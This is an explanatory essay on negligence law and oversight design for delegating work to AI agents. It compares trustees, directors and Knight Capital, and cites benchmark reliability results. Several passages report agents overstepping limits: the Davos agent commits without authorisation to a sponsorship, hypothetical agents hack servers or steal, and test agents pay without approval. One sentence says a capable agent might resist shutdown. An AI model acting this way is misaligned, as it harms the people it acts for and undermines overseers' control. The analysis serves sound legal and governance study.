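# Reasonable care in delegating work to AI agents and designing their oversight

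## What delegating to an AI agent involves, and what the law means by reasonable care

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle insurance claims, and individuals use them to book travel and send messages. Someone who delegates to an agent hands over a whole task, including the choice of steps, and often learns only afterwards how it went. If the agent causes harm, the people who delegated to it may be held responsible for that decision. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, the usual test is whether they took reasonable care.

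### What makes software an agent

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with more than twenty members of the country's legal community, identifies three features that bear on liability. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it runs for some time between instruction and outcome without a person stepping in. It plans by breaking a goal into parts, choosing a route and trying another if that one fails. It also acts through tools, usually conventional code such as a database query or a payment interface, which the language model at its core can call. These tools largely determine how much damage a malfunction can do.

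A chatbot lacks most of this. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by the length of the causal chain. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. When an agent is told to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the user may hear nothing more until the confirmation arrives, after the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket. Ordinary software can also act unattended, as when a standing order pays the rent every month, but a programmer fixed its steps in advance.

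One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed, without Heyneman's authorisation, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

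Agents differ in how much they do alone. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes five levels, from a tool that does only what someone asks in the moment to an "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments in between, as assistants that propose next steps or "operators" that carry out a bounded workflow from start to finish once someone authorises it.

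Agents' capabilities have changed since then. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. It also reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a finished model. Anyone deciding whether to delegate a particular job therefore needs to know how well agents do that kind of work.

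Public benchmarks are of limited help. The evaluation group METR grades agents by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, typically 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. METR gives no figure for 99% reliability because measuring it would take many more tasks. Its test tasks are also tidier than most paid work. In May 2026 METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure as they grow.

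### An invented invoice agent, and the parties around it

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its supplier invoices, 2,000 of them a month. The agent gets 0.5% of the payments wrong, or ten a month, and each wrong payment loses $1,200 on average. The expected loss is therefore 2,000 × 0.005 × $1,200 = $12,000 a month, or $6 per invoice. Each payment is easy, and METR would class the work as one short task repeated 2,000 times. The repetition causes the trouble, because it turns an error rate that nobody would notice over a week of paying bills by hand into a steady monthly cost.

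Several parties come between the underlying model and whoever bears that loss. The list below is a slightly shortened version of IMDA's, with the invented company's case alongside.

| Actor | What it mainly controls | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training of the model, general safety testing, disclosure of known weaknesses | The firm that makes the language model |
| Tool provider | The code of the tools, access controls, rate limits | The firm behind the payment interface |
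| System provider | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, features for approval and monitoring | The software house that sells the invoice agent |
| Deployer | The use case, permissions, procedures for human oversight | The company that pays the invoices |
| User | Day-to-day instructions, review at set points | The accounts clerk who starts each run |
| Third party | Very little, beyond a complaint or a claim | A supplier whose money went elsewhere |

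One firm can fill several of these roles. A company that builds its own agent, for example, is both system provider and deployer. Firms nearer the bottom of the chain tend to know more about the actual job but have less power to change the model's behaviour. The deploying company knows its own supplier list, which the developer has never seen, but it cannot retrain the model. IMDA's working group leaned towards expecting developers to provide general safeguards and deployers to provide safeguards fitted to the use case, though some members thought developers should carry more of the responsibility because they have the most control over the model.

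### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that is not too remote.

Countries differ on when someone owes a duty of care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes an American trend towards a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, which is so broad that defendants seldom contest it. Singapore's courts require foreseeable damage, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and no policy reason to refuse a duty. The requirement of a close relationship could matter a good deal for agents. IMDA's group considered an assistant that hacks into a cloud provider's servers to fetch its user's data. The group was unsure whether the firm that built the assistant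 had a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty, since the firm might then owe a duty to everyone.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person in the same position. The standard is objective. Choi gives the example of drivers, whom courts judge alike whether they race professionally or passed the test last week. Foresight is also judged objectively, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a defendant's own document does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A company therefore cannot show that duplicate invoices were unforeseeable merely by pointing out that its risk assessment omitted them.

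The core factual question in causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the invented company skipped a weekly reconciliation, a claimant must still show that reconciling would have caught the payment in question. With agents, it is also hard to tell whether the model, the system built on it or the user's instruction produced the error. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could manage this with familiar rules on shared fault, while others considered the problem of proof exceptionally difficult.

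An agent's unpredictability gives a deployer only a limited argument that the harm was too remote, because courts generally ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not the precise route. In IMDA's example, a trading agent loses money for others by stealing from their accounts. Nobody foresaw the theft, but financial loss was always foreseeable. Choi applies the same reasoning to developers who release a volatile system without proper controls. Yao accepts that foreseeability at this level of generality can establish a duty but objects that it does little to divide the fault among several parties, which seems right. If an agent causes a wholly unexpected type of harm, this reasoning does not apply, and the loss may stay with the victim.

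Choi also notes that American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss and leave such disputes to contract, with an exception for professional malpractice. The misdirected payments in the invoice example are purely financial loss, and much of it will fall on the company itself. The company's own carelessness can still matter, for instance if it sues the system provider and the provider argues that the company should have been watching.

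### How much care is reasonable

A reply of that kind produced the best-known formula in the field. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank off Manhattan with a cargo of flour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and it broke adrift and struck a tanker's propeller. The bargee, the owner's attendant on the barge, had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called the tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court therefore had to decide whether the owner was careless in having nobody there.

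Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would avert. Hand held that in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse. He added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner recovered its collision damage in full and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

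In practice, according to the law-school notes *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, one estimates the probability and severity of the harm, identifies the precaution a reasonable person would have taken, and weighs its burden against the expected harm. Suppose the invented company could buy an automated second check that catches eight of the ten wrong payments each month, preventing $9,600 in losses. The formula requires the check if it costs $4,000 a month, but not if it costs $11,000. Although $11,000 is less than the total expected loss of $12,000, the check would not prevent the last $2,400 of that loss. By the same arithmetic, paying a clerk to redo every invoice is worth at most $6 an invoice, and only if the clerk never makes a mistake.

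The formula is less precise than it looks, because a company with a new agent does not know P. It also treats an average loss of $1,200 the same way whether it comes from ten modest slips every month or from years of trivial ones followed by a single ruinous transfer, though a prudent finance director would not. Hand wrote only that the algebra "possibly" brought the idea into relief, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that its standing as a definition of negligence is still disputed. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law quoted in H2O's open casebook *Breach of Duty*, keeps likelihood, severity and burden as the "primary factors" in a judgement about all the circumstances.

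Custom, meaning what others in the same position do, is one of those circumstances, but it is not decisive. Hand left open whether harbour custom might excuse a bargee's absence at night, but he also cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for having nobody aboard, even though leaving it unattended was the local custom. According to Choi, the modern equivalent is that following industry standards is no defence if the entire industry lags behind acceptable precautions, but no one has to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a developer's failure to carry out rigorous adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, as strong evidence of breach.

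Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if they break a statute without excuse and the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that resulted and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. A reasonable attempt to comply counts as an excuse.

Courts judge professionals such as doctors and lawyers by the customs of their own profession, including those of a respectable minority within it. Choi thinks this standard may also suit AI developers, because their methods are still changing quickly. It is harder to see what custom a deployer could appeal to. IMDA's group agreed that too few safeguards would be a breach, but found it difficult to say what level would be reasonable.

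### Attribution, fault and strict liability

Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier. Attribution is the question of whether that payment is the company's own act. The answer determines matters such as whether a deal the agent makes binds the company. A human agent can bind an employer within the authority the employer gave, but agency law assumes that both parties are legal persons, and an AI agent is not one. Heyneman's sponsorship raises this problem.

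Whether a company was careless is a separate question from whether a payment binds it. A company can be bound by a payment it took every sensible step to prevent, and it can be careless for months before anything goes wrong. Strict liability differs from both because it makes a defendant pay for certain harms however careful it was.

The three are easy to confuse because the AI agent itself bears no duty in any of them. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an AI agent cannot owe duties. The duty therefore has to fall on someone else, such as the deployer. Under California's AB 316, people and companies that build, alter or use AI cannot defend themselves simply by arguing that it acted on its own, but a plaintiff claiming negligence must still prove carelessness.

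### From single actions to arrangements

A court can ask how carefully a clerk handled a misdirected payment, but if an AI agent made the payment unattended, the court can only judge people's earlier choices. These include deciding that the agent's work was good enough to act on without redoing it, giving it access to the account, and settling who would check it and at which points. Much recent writing on agents therefore claims, in some form, that the law is coming to judge care more by the choice of these arrangements than by the quality of single actions.

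This claim is not settled law. In its favour, IMDA's group would judge deployers by their safeguards and their choice of use cases, and some members regarded the degree of autonomy as a design choice for which people can be held responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australian enforcement cases in which the bank Westpac and the casino operator Crown broke the law by lacking adequate automated systems. However, those cases arose under financial regulation and concerned too little automation.

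The shift may also be less new than it sounds. In 1947, the court in *Carroll Towing* faulted an owner for leaving a barge unattended, and courts have long had rules for trustees and directors who delegate. The single event also still matters for causation, because a claimant has to show that a better arrangement would have stopped this particular payment. IMDA's group accepted that the agent might still do harm even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care. In that case, a test of arrangements, correctly applied, leaves the victim to bear the loss.

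## How the law already judges trustees, directors and firms that delegate

A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, and often knows much less about investing than the professionals available for hire. Trust law therefore developed rules, long before AI agents existed, on when a trustee may delegate a task that calls for judgement and what they remain responsible for afterwards. Courts now judge a trustee who delegates largely by how they set up and supervised the delegation. Employers, company directors and stockbrokers face related rules, but the consequences differ considerably when harm follows despite a sound arrangement.

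### Trustees

For much of the twentieth century, American trustees could not, in theory, delegate the choice of investments. *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (Langbein, 1994) explains that under the 1959 *Restatement* of trust law, a trustee could take an adviser's recommendations but had to form an independent judgement on them. In practice, a trustee who routinely "decides" to do what the adviser "recommends" has already delegated the choice. When an investment went wrong, the two sides argued about whether the trustee had really made up their own mind, which Langbein thought was the wrong question. Once the law allows delegation, a court can ask instead whether the trustee took due care in choosing, instructing and monitoring the agent. A company whose clerk clicks "approve" on every payment that an invoice agent proposes is in much the same position as a trustee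 who routinely follows an adviser's recommendations.

The older law allowed trustees to delegate "ministerial" tasks but not "discretionary" ones. Langbein calls this distinction a labelling game, because even menial tasks involve some discretion.

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute for states to adopt, reversed the ban. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023) reports that more than 45 states, including Washington, D.C., have adopted it, and that the terms of a particular trust can override it. Section 9, as it appears in the Rhode Island Legislature's *Rhode Island Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (1996), lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate in the circumstances. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically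 reviewing the agent's performance and compliance with those terms. A trustee who does so is not liable to the beneficiaries for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation.

The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) also requires trustees to inquire into an investment agent's experience, performance history, professional licensing and insurance against errors. Under the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003), courts must judge a trustee on the facts at the time of the decision, "not by hindsight". The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of management and investment functions* gives institutions that hire outside managers for their funds the same duties to select the managers, set their terms and review their work.

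The Act also changed how trustees are judged. Ryan (1998), in *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321*, told Alaska's legislators that the standard would be the overall performance of a trust's assets, not the performance of specific ones. One bad investment therefore does not prove a breach. By the same reasoning, ten misdirected payments out of 2,000 would not alone prove that the invented company had delegated badly.

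Under England's Trustee Act 1925, trustees were seldom liable for losses an agent caused, because the claimant usually had to prove "wilful default", meaning a conscious or reckless breach of duty. According to its official notes, the *Trustee Act 2000* replaced those provisions with an ordinary duty of care in order to protect beneficiaries better. English law had been too lax about delegation and American law too strict, but both now apply nearly the same test, which examines how the trustee arranged the delegation.

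The *Trustee Act 2000* is more specific than its American counterpart about the terms of delegation. Trustees of a private trust may not delegate decisions about how to distribute its assets. Before they delegate investment or the management of property, they must write a policy statement on how the agent should do the job, and the agent must agree in writing to comply with it. Unless it is reasonably necessary, they may not accept terms that limit the agent's liability, allow conflicts of interest or let the agent appoint a substitute.

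While the agent is acting, the trustees must keep the arrangements under review and consider whether they need to intervene, for example by giving directions or revoking the appointment. If they think they need to intervene, they must do so. A trustee who took proper care in making and reviewing the arrangements is not liable for the agent's defaults.

### Employers

Under section 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employer or other principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent acting on its behalf. Open Casebook lists this alongside other routes to liability, such as giving someone apparent authority that they then use to commit fraud. In North Carolina, the plaintiff must prove the employer's negligence by the greater weight of the evidence, according to the UNC School of Government's *Employment Relationship*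 (2023).

When an employee is careless on the job, though, the plaintiff usually doesn't need to prove negligent selection or supervision. An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it hired and supervised them impeccably. Selection and supervision matter mainly when the employee was acting outside the job or the worker was an independent contractor, because a hirer is not normally liable for a contractor's torts. Section 411 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, quoted in a Minnesota decision on FindLaw, makes a hirer liable for failing to take reasonable care to employ a competent and careful contractor. It covers only physical harm, so it would not apply to the invented company's misdirected payments.

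If a court treats an AI agent like an employee, the deployer is liable for the agent's errors, however good its arrangements for delegation and oversight were. If the court treats the agent like a contractor, those arrangements may decide the case. The employee comparison also needs some adjustment, because an employer is liable for its employee's torts, and software cannot commit a tort if it owes no duties.

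### Directors

Company directors delegate almost everything. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees. The protection extends to outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence. An AI agent's analysis fits awkwardly here because the section refers to reliance on persons. A director would probably be safer relying on an officer who had checked the analysis and was willing to vouch for it.

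Directors also have to make sure that bad news can reach them. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court reviewed the settlement of a suit against the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for gathering and reporting information. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The directors in that case won because their bank had a reporting system, even though it had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions.

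In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), by contrast, the court let a shareholders' suit proceed. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had managers responsible for food safety and underwent government inspections. But according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety from management, although it was the central risk for a company that sold only ice cream.

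These cases support a narrower conclusion than the trust statutes do. Directors are liable for bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, and even a mediocre oversight system will usually protect them. A company could be held liable for negligence over its invoice agent while its directors owed nothing, because they had requested and read a quarterly report on payment errors.

### Knight Capital

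The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished the broker Knight Capital because an algorithm it used lacked necessary controls. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it built up unwanted positions in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The software at fault was an automated router, not AI, that sent each customer's order to exchanges as one or more smaller orders.

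According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the router from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

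At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading started, the eighth server kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

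Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool didn't raise automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to find the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the firm later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped to rescue it.

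The SEC brought its case against Knight under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

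Most of the charges concerned missing controls. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, had no firm-wide limit that could stop trading automatically, and lacked procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. The SEC also criticised Knight's review of its own controls, because Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in a live market, and it had fixed only that fault. A few charges concerned the orders themselves, because Knight had wrongly marked short sales (sales of borrowed shares) as ordinary sales.

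The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the episode. If the check had cost $100 of a second technician's time, it would have been worth making under Learned Hand's formula as long as its chance of preventing a $460 million loss was better than one in 4.6 million.

The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence about negligence than about regulation. The market access rule required the controls, so the SEC did not have to prove that a reasonable broker would have had them. The case also settled, so no court tested the legal arguments. The trading loss was surely a greater deterrent than the penalty, which was less than 3% of it.

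### Select, specify, review

All four kinds of delegator must choose whom or what to rely on, specify what it may do, and review its performance, but the benefit of doing so varies among them.

| Delegator | Select | Specify | Review | Position after taking proper care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Choose the agent with care | Set scope and terms, in England with a written policy for managing assets | Review periodically and intervene if necessary | Not liable for the agent's decisions |
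| Employer | Hire competent people | Train and instruct them | Supervise them, and dismiss them if unfit | Not negligent, but still answers for employees' torts on the job |
| Director | Rely on suitable experts | Set up a reporting system | Respond to what it reports | Not personally liable, though the company may be |
| Broker with automated trading | Test code and check its installation | Set limits that software enforces | Review at least yearly, with the chief executive's certificate | Complies with the rule, but bears its own trading losses |

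Trustees and directors can both escape personal liability by taking proper care, but whoever suffers the loss may still be able to claim against someone else. A director's company may have to pay. Under section 9, the agent who makes the investment decisions owes the trust a duty of care, so the beneficiaries may have a claim against the agent instead of the trustee. Langbein describes a similar arrangement in the federal pension statute of 1974, which let trustees delegate investment but imposed fiduciary duties (the strict duties of someone managing another's affairs) on everyone with discretion over the plan's assets. An AI agent cannot take on liability in this way, because it has no assets and owes no duties, and an injured supplier cannot sue it. A deployer who selects, specifies and reviews carefully therefore has a weaker case for escaping liability than a trustee who does the same,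 unless the system provider takes on the agent's share of the responsibility.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to the ICLR 2026 conference, reaches a similar view of the provider. It argues that agency law is a poor ready-made solution because it assumes one principal and one agent. The firms that train, host and adapt a model all shape its behaviour alongside the user, and a provider's instructions can override the user's, so the agent's loyalty is divided from the start. An agent that obeyed only the user would be an "AI henchman" that carried out illegal commands. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what the software does. Providers' terms of service often limit that responsibility instead, through liability caps and compulsory arbitration. English trustees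 could accept such a cap from a human investment manager only if it were reasonably necessary.

Selection is also harder because not everything on the Kansas list applies to an AI agent. It has no professional licence, and any insurance belongs to the companies behind it. It can have a performance history, but that history may stop being a good guide when the provider replaces the underlying model. Researchers at New York University are more hopeful about adapting the old duties. *AI and Accountability*, from the NYU Information Law Institute, describes work on verifying that AI systems comply with duties of loyalty and care in fields that already impose them, such as finance and health. A reliable certificate of compliance could partly substitute for a professional licence.

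### Controlling an agent that has nothing to lose

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents will work on AI ones. The first is incentives, such as profit shares and penalties. These appeal to self-interest, which an AI agent does not have by default, and giving it some would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong fault. They discourage disloyalty, such as a chief executive enriching himself at the shareholders' expense, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation is often just incompetent.

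Monitoring is difficult even with people, because a principal often hires an agent for skills the principal lacks. AI agents are harder to monitor because they act quickly, at scale and unpredictably. Kolt notes that it is awkward to rely on people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. People's trust in this arrangement could also make a failure more damaging. Monitoring only identifies problems, so someone still has to act on them.

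Kolt argues that the usual sanctions also work poorly on AI agents, because fines, prison and disgrace do not deter something that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Switching an agent off may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist.

Much of this argument concerns disciplining the agent, but trust law places its duties on the trustee, who has money and a reputation to lose, as does a deployer. Cutting off an invoice agent's access to the bank account protects the company whether or not losing access matters to the agent, and it can be quicker than dismissing an investment manager. Kolt's point about incompetence favours the older duties, since a trustee has always had to check that an agent was competent as well as honest. The doubts about monitoring are harder to answer, because review is one of the three things a careful delegator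 has to do.

Periodic review relies on errors building up slowly enough for someone to notice them. Knight lost its money too quickly for such a review to help. Suppose an update makes the invented company's invoice agent misread a layout that a tenth of its invoices use. In one monthly run, the agent would misdirect 200 payments and lose 200 × $1,200 = $240,000, twenty times the usual monthly loss, and a review at the end of the month would come too late. Other companies using the same agent could suffer the same error on the same day, whereas a careless clerk makes mistakes in only one office.

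Repeated errors also weaken the comparison with a trustee's portfolio. Courts can overlook one bad investment partly because trustees normally have to diversify, so a single failure does little harm to the whole. Two thousand payments by one model are not diversified in that way. The market access rule suggests a partial remedy, which is to build limits into the software that reject an order before it reaches the market. Someone still has to review whether the limits are right, but can do so at a human pace.

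### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated to bodies they cannot fully understand. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) examines how Congress and the American courts control government agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. The analysis, which Caputo describes as preliminary, concerns letting AI systems help govern AI, not routine tasks such as paying invoices. The parallel is still useful because it does not depend on the overseer being able to judge each decision on its merits.

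Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its actions, and it must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that AI systems may need similarly limited mandates, with some matters, such as thresholds for critical risks, left to people or kept under close human direction. The invented company could supply such a principle by telling its agent to "pay invoices that match an approved purchase order", whereas "manage our supplier payments" would leave the agent to decide what the job was.

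Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A court that cannot tell whether an agency chose the right pollution limit can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than ones made up afterwards. Caputo would also require AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures, with a person approving very large changes. In one of his examples, an AI that allocates a company's safety-testing resources would have to explain its allocations and get human approval for any huge shift in them.

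Administrative law also lets the public comment on proposed rules, because people affected by a decision may know things the agency does not and because taking part makes the result more legitimate. Public comment would be harder to apply to a private company, but its suppliers would probably be the first to know if an invoice agent changed their bank details by mistake.

Of these ideas, the requirement to give reasons is the most promising for a deployer but also the most fragile, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its decision. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning will give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human officials, so that AI systems would compare favourably with government agencies. Until they do, a company would be wiser to ask its invoice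 agent for things a clerk can check independently, such as the purchase order and the bank details it used. A misdirected payment may also be unrecoverable by the time anyone reads the reason for it, whereas a court can strike down an agency's rule months after the agency made it.

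## Deciding whether a task can be handed over

Trust law now accepts that choosing investments is suitable to delegate, so a trustee can start by looking for a competent manager. No one has established which tasks are suitable for AI agents. The same software may be good enough to pay a stationery bill but far from good enough to settle a disputed building contract, so a company has to examine the task before the agent.

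### Checking, undoing and the size of the loss

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should weigh, including its complexity, its duration and how much private information the agent would need. The paper is a proposal, not an experiment, and is written with a future market in mind where agents hire other agents. Of the eleven, verifiability, reversibility and criticality most directly affect whether a company can act on an agent's work without redoing it.

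Verifiability is how easily the result can be checked. If code has to pass a set of tests, the delegator needs little trust in whatever wrote it. Open-ended research takes a lot of work to check, so the delegator must either trust the agent a great deal or supervise it closely. Tomašev and colleagues would allow delegation only where someone can verify the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each piece is checkable. For example, a decision to pay an invoice is hard to verify as a whole, but ordinary software can check whether a purchase order exists, the amounts agree and the bank account is the one on file. There is no easy way to check whether a consultant worked the hours on the invoice, so a person should keep that part.

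When a task is split up, every piece can look right while the whole is wrong. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four current models 50 simulated banking tasks. In one task, the agents had to credit a customer for returned purchases and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they credited amounts that already had the fees deducted, then charged the fees again. Either step would pass a quick inspection, so the company also needs to check the total.

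Reversibility is how far the effects of a task can be undone. An email, for example, can be undone until it is sent. Payments are only partly reversible. Wiggins, finance chief of the benchmarking organisation APQC, writes in *Metric of the month detect and prevent duplicate or erroneous payments* that suppliers may not return money promptly unless asked, that some will not cooperate, and that recovery has its own cost. A company can make payments more reversible by delaying their release, provided someone checks them in the meantime. If the agent prepares payments on Monday and the bank releases them on Wednesday, an error that a clerk finds on Tuesday costs almost nothing.

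A task's criticality, or how much harm a failure would do, affects whether to hand it to an agent. Tomašev and colleagues think formal delegation can take more effort than a short, predictable, low-stakes task is worth. For high-stakes tasks, the monitoring an agent needs may make a human worker cheaper. High stakes alone need not rule out an agent, though, if its work is easy to check and undo. The worst candidates are high-stakes tasks whose results are hard to check and can't be undone.

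The task may also not need an agent. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that a team write an "Agency Justification Record" before choosing an agent. The record covers six criteria, such as whether the steps are too varied to fix in advance, and a list of disqualifiers, such as a fixed workflow that already does the job adequately. In their worked examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes, while one that reviews code fails because the rules are explicit and a simpler system would do. By that test, the invented company could leave much of its work to conventional matching software, which 69% of the respondents in APQC's accounts payable research had at least partly adopted. The agent would be worth having for invoices that fixed rules can't handle, such as those with unfamiliar layouts or for part deliveries.

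Arora and colleagues also rule out using agents for irreversible or high-stakes actions. A strict reading would exclude hospital discharges and most payments. Their own discharge agent qualifies because a clinician signs off before anything becomes final, so the rule seems to apply only to actions taken without such a check.

### What benchmark scores are worth

A company choosing an agent will usually see its benchmark scores first. Most scores report an agent's average success rate, but a company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs to know how consistently it succeeds when it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability rose only a little. In the customer-service benchmark,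 wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

An agent that can complete a task once may be far from completing it every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, GPT-5.4 solved 91% of tasks at least once in twenty tries but only 31% on all twenty. Newer models have the same trouble with harder work. Rupawalla ran each banking task eight times with four models. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on the single-instruction tasks, fully completing 55% of its attempts, but it succeeded all eight times on only 8 of the 25 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid suppliers by $21,320 in five of its eight attempts at an equipment-financing task. Rupawalla concludes that agents should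 not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. That is too broad for routine invoices, which are much simpler than these tasks, but it is up to the company to show that its own invoices are routine.

The best agent also depends on whether the delegator can check the work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it on all five attempts at 15 tasks and Opus at only 9. Someone who can test several versions of a program and keep the best would favour Opus, while someone who needs a single attempt to be right would favour Astra. Some tasks, such as paying an invoice, allow only one attempt.

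Overall rankings can hide the failure a company cares about most. Grok 4.7 had the lowest completion rate on the single-instruction banking tasks. But on nine other tasks that Rupawalla audited for compliance with approvals, it made no unapproved payments in 67 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon paid without approval, or paid too much, in 17 of 64.

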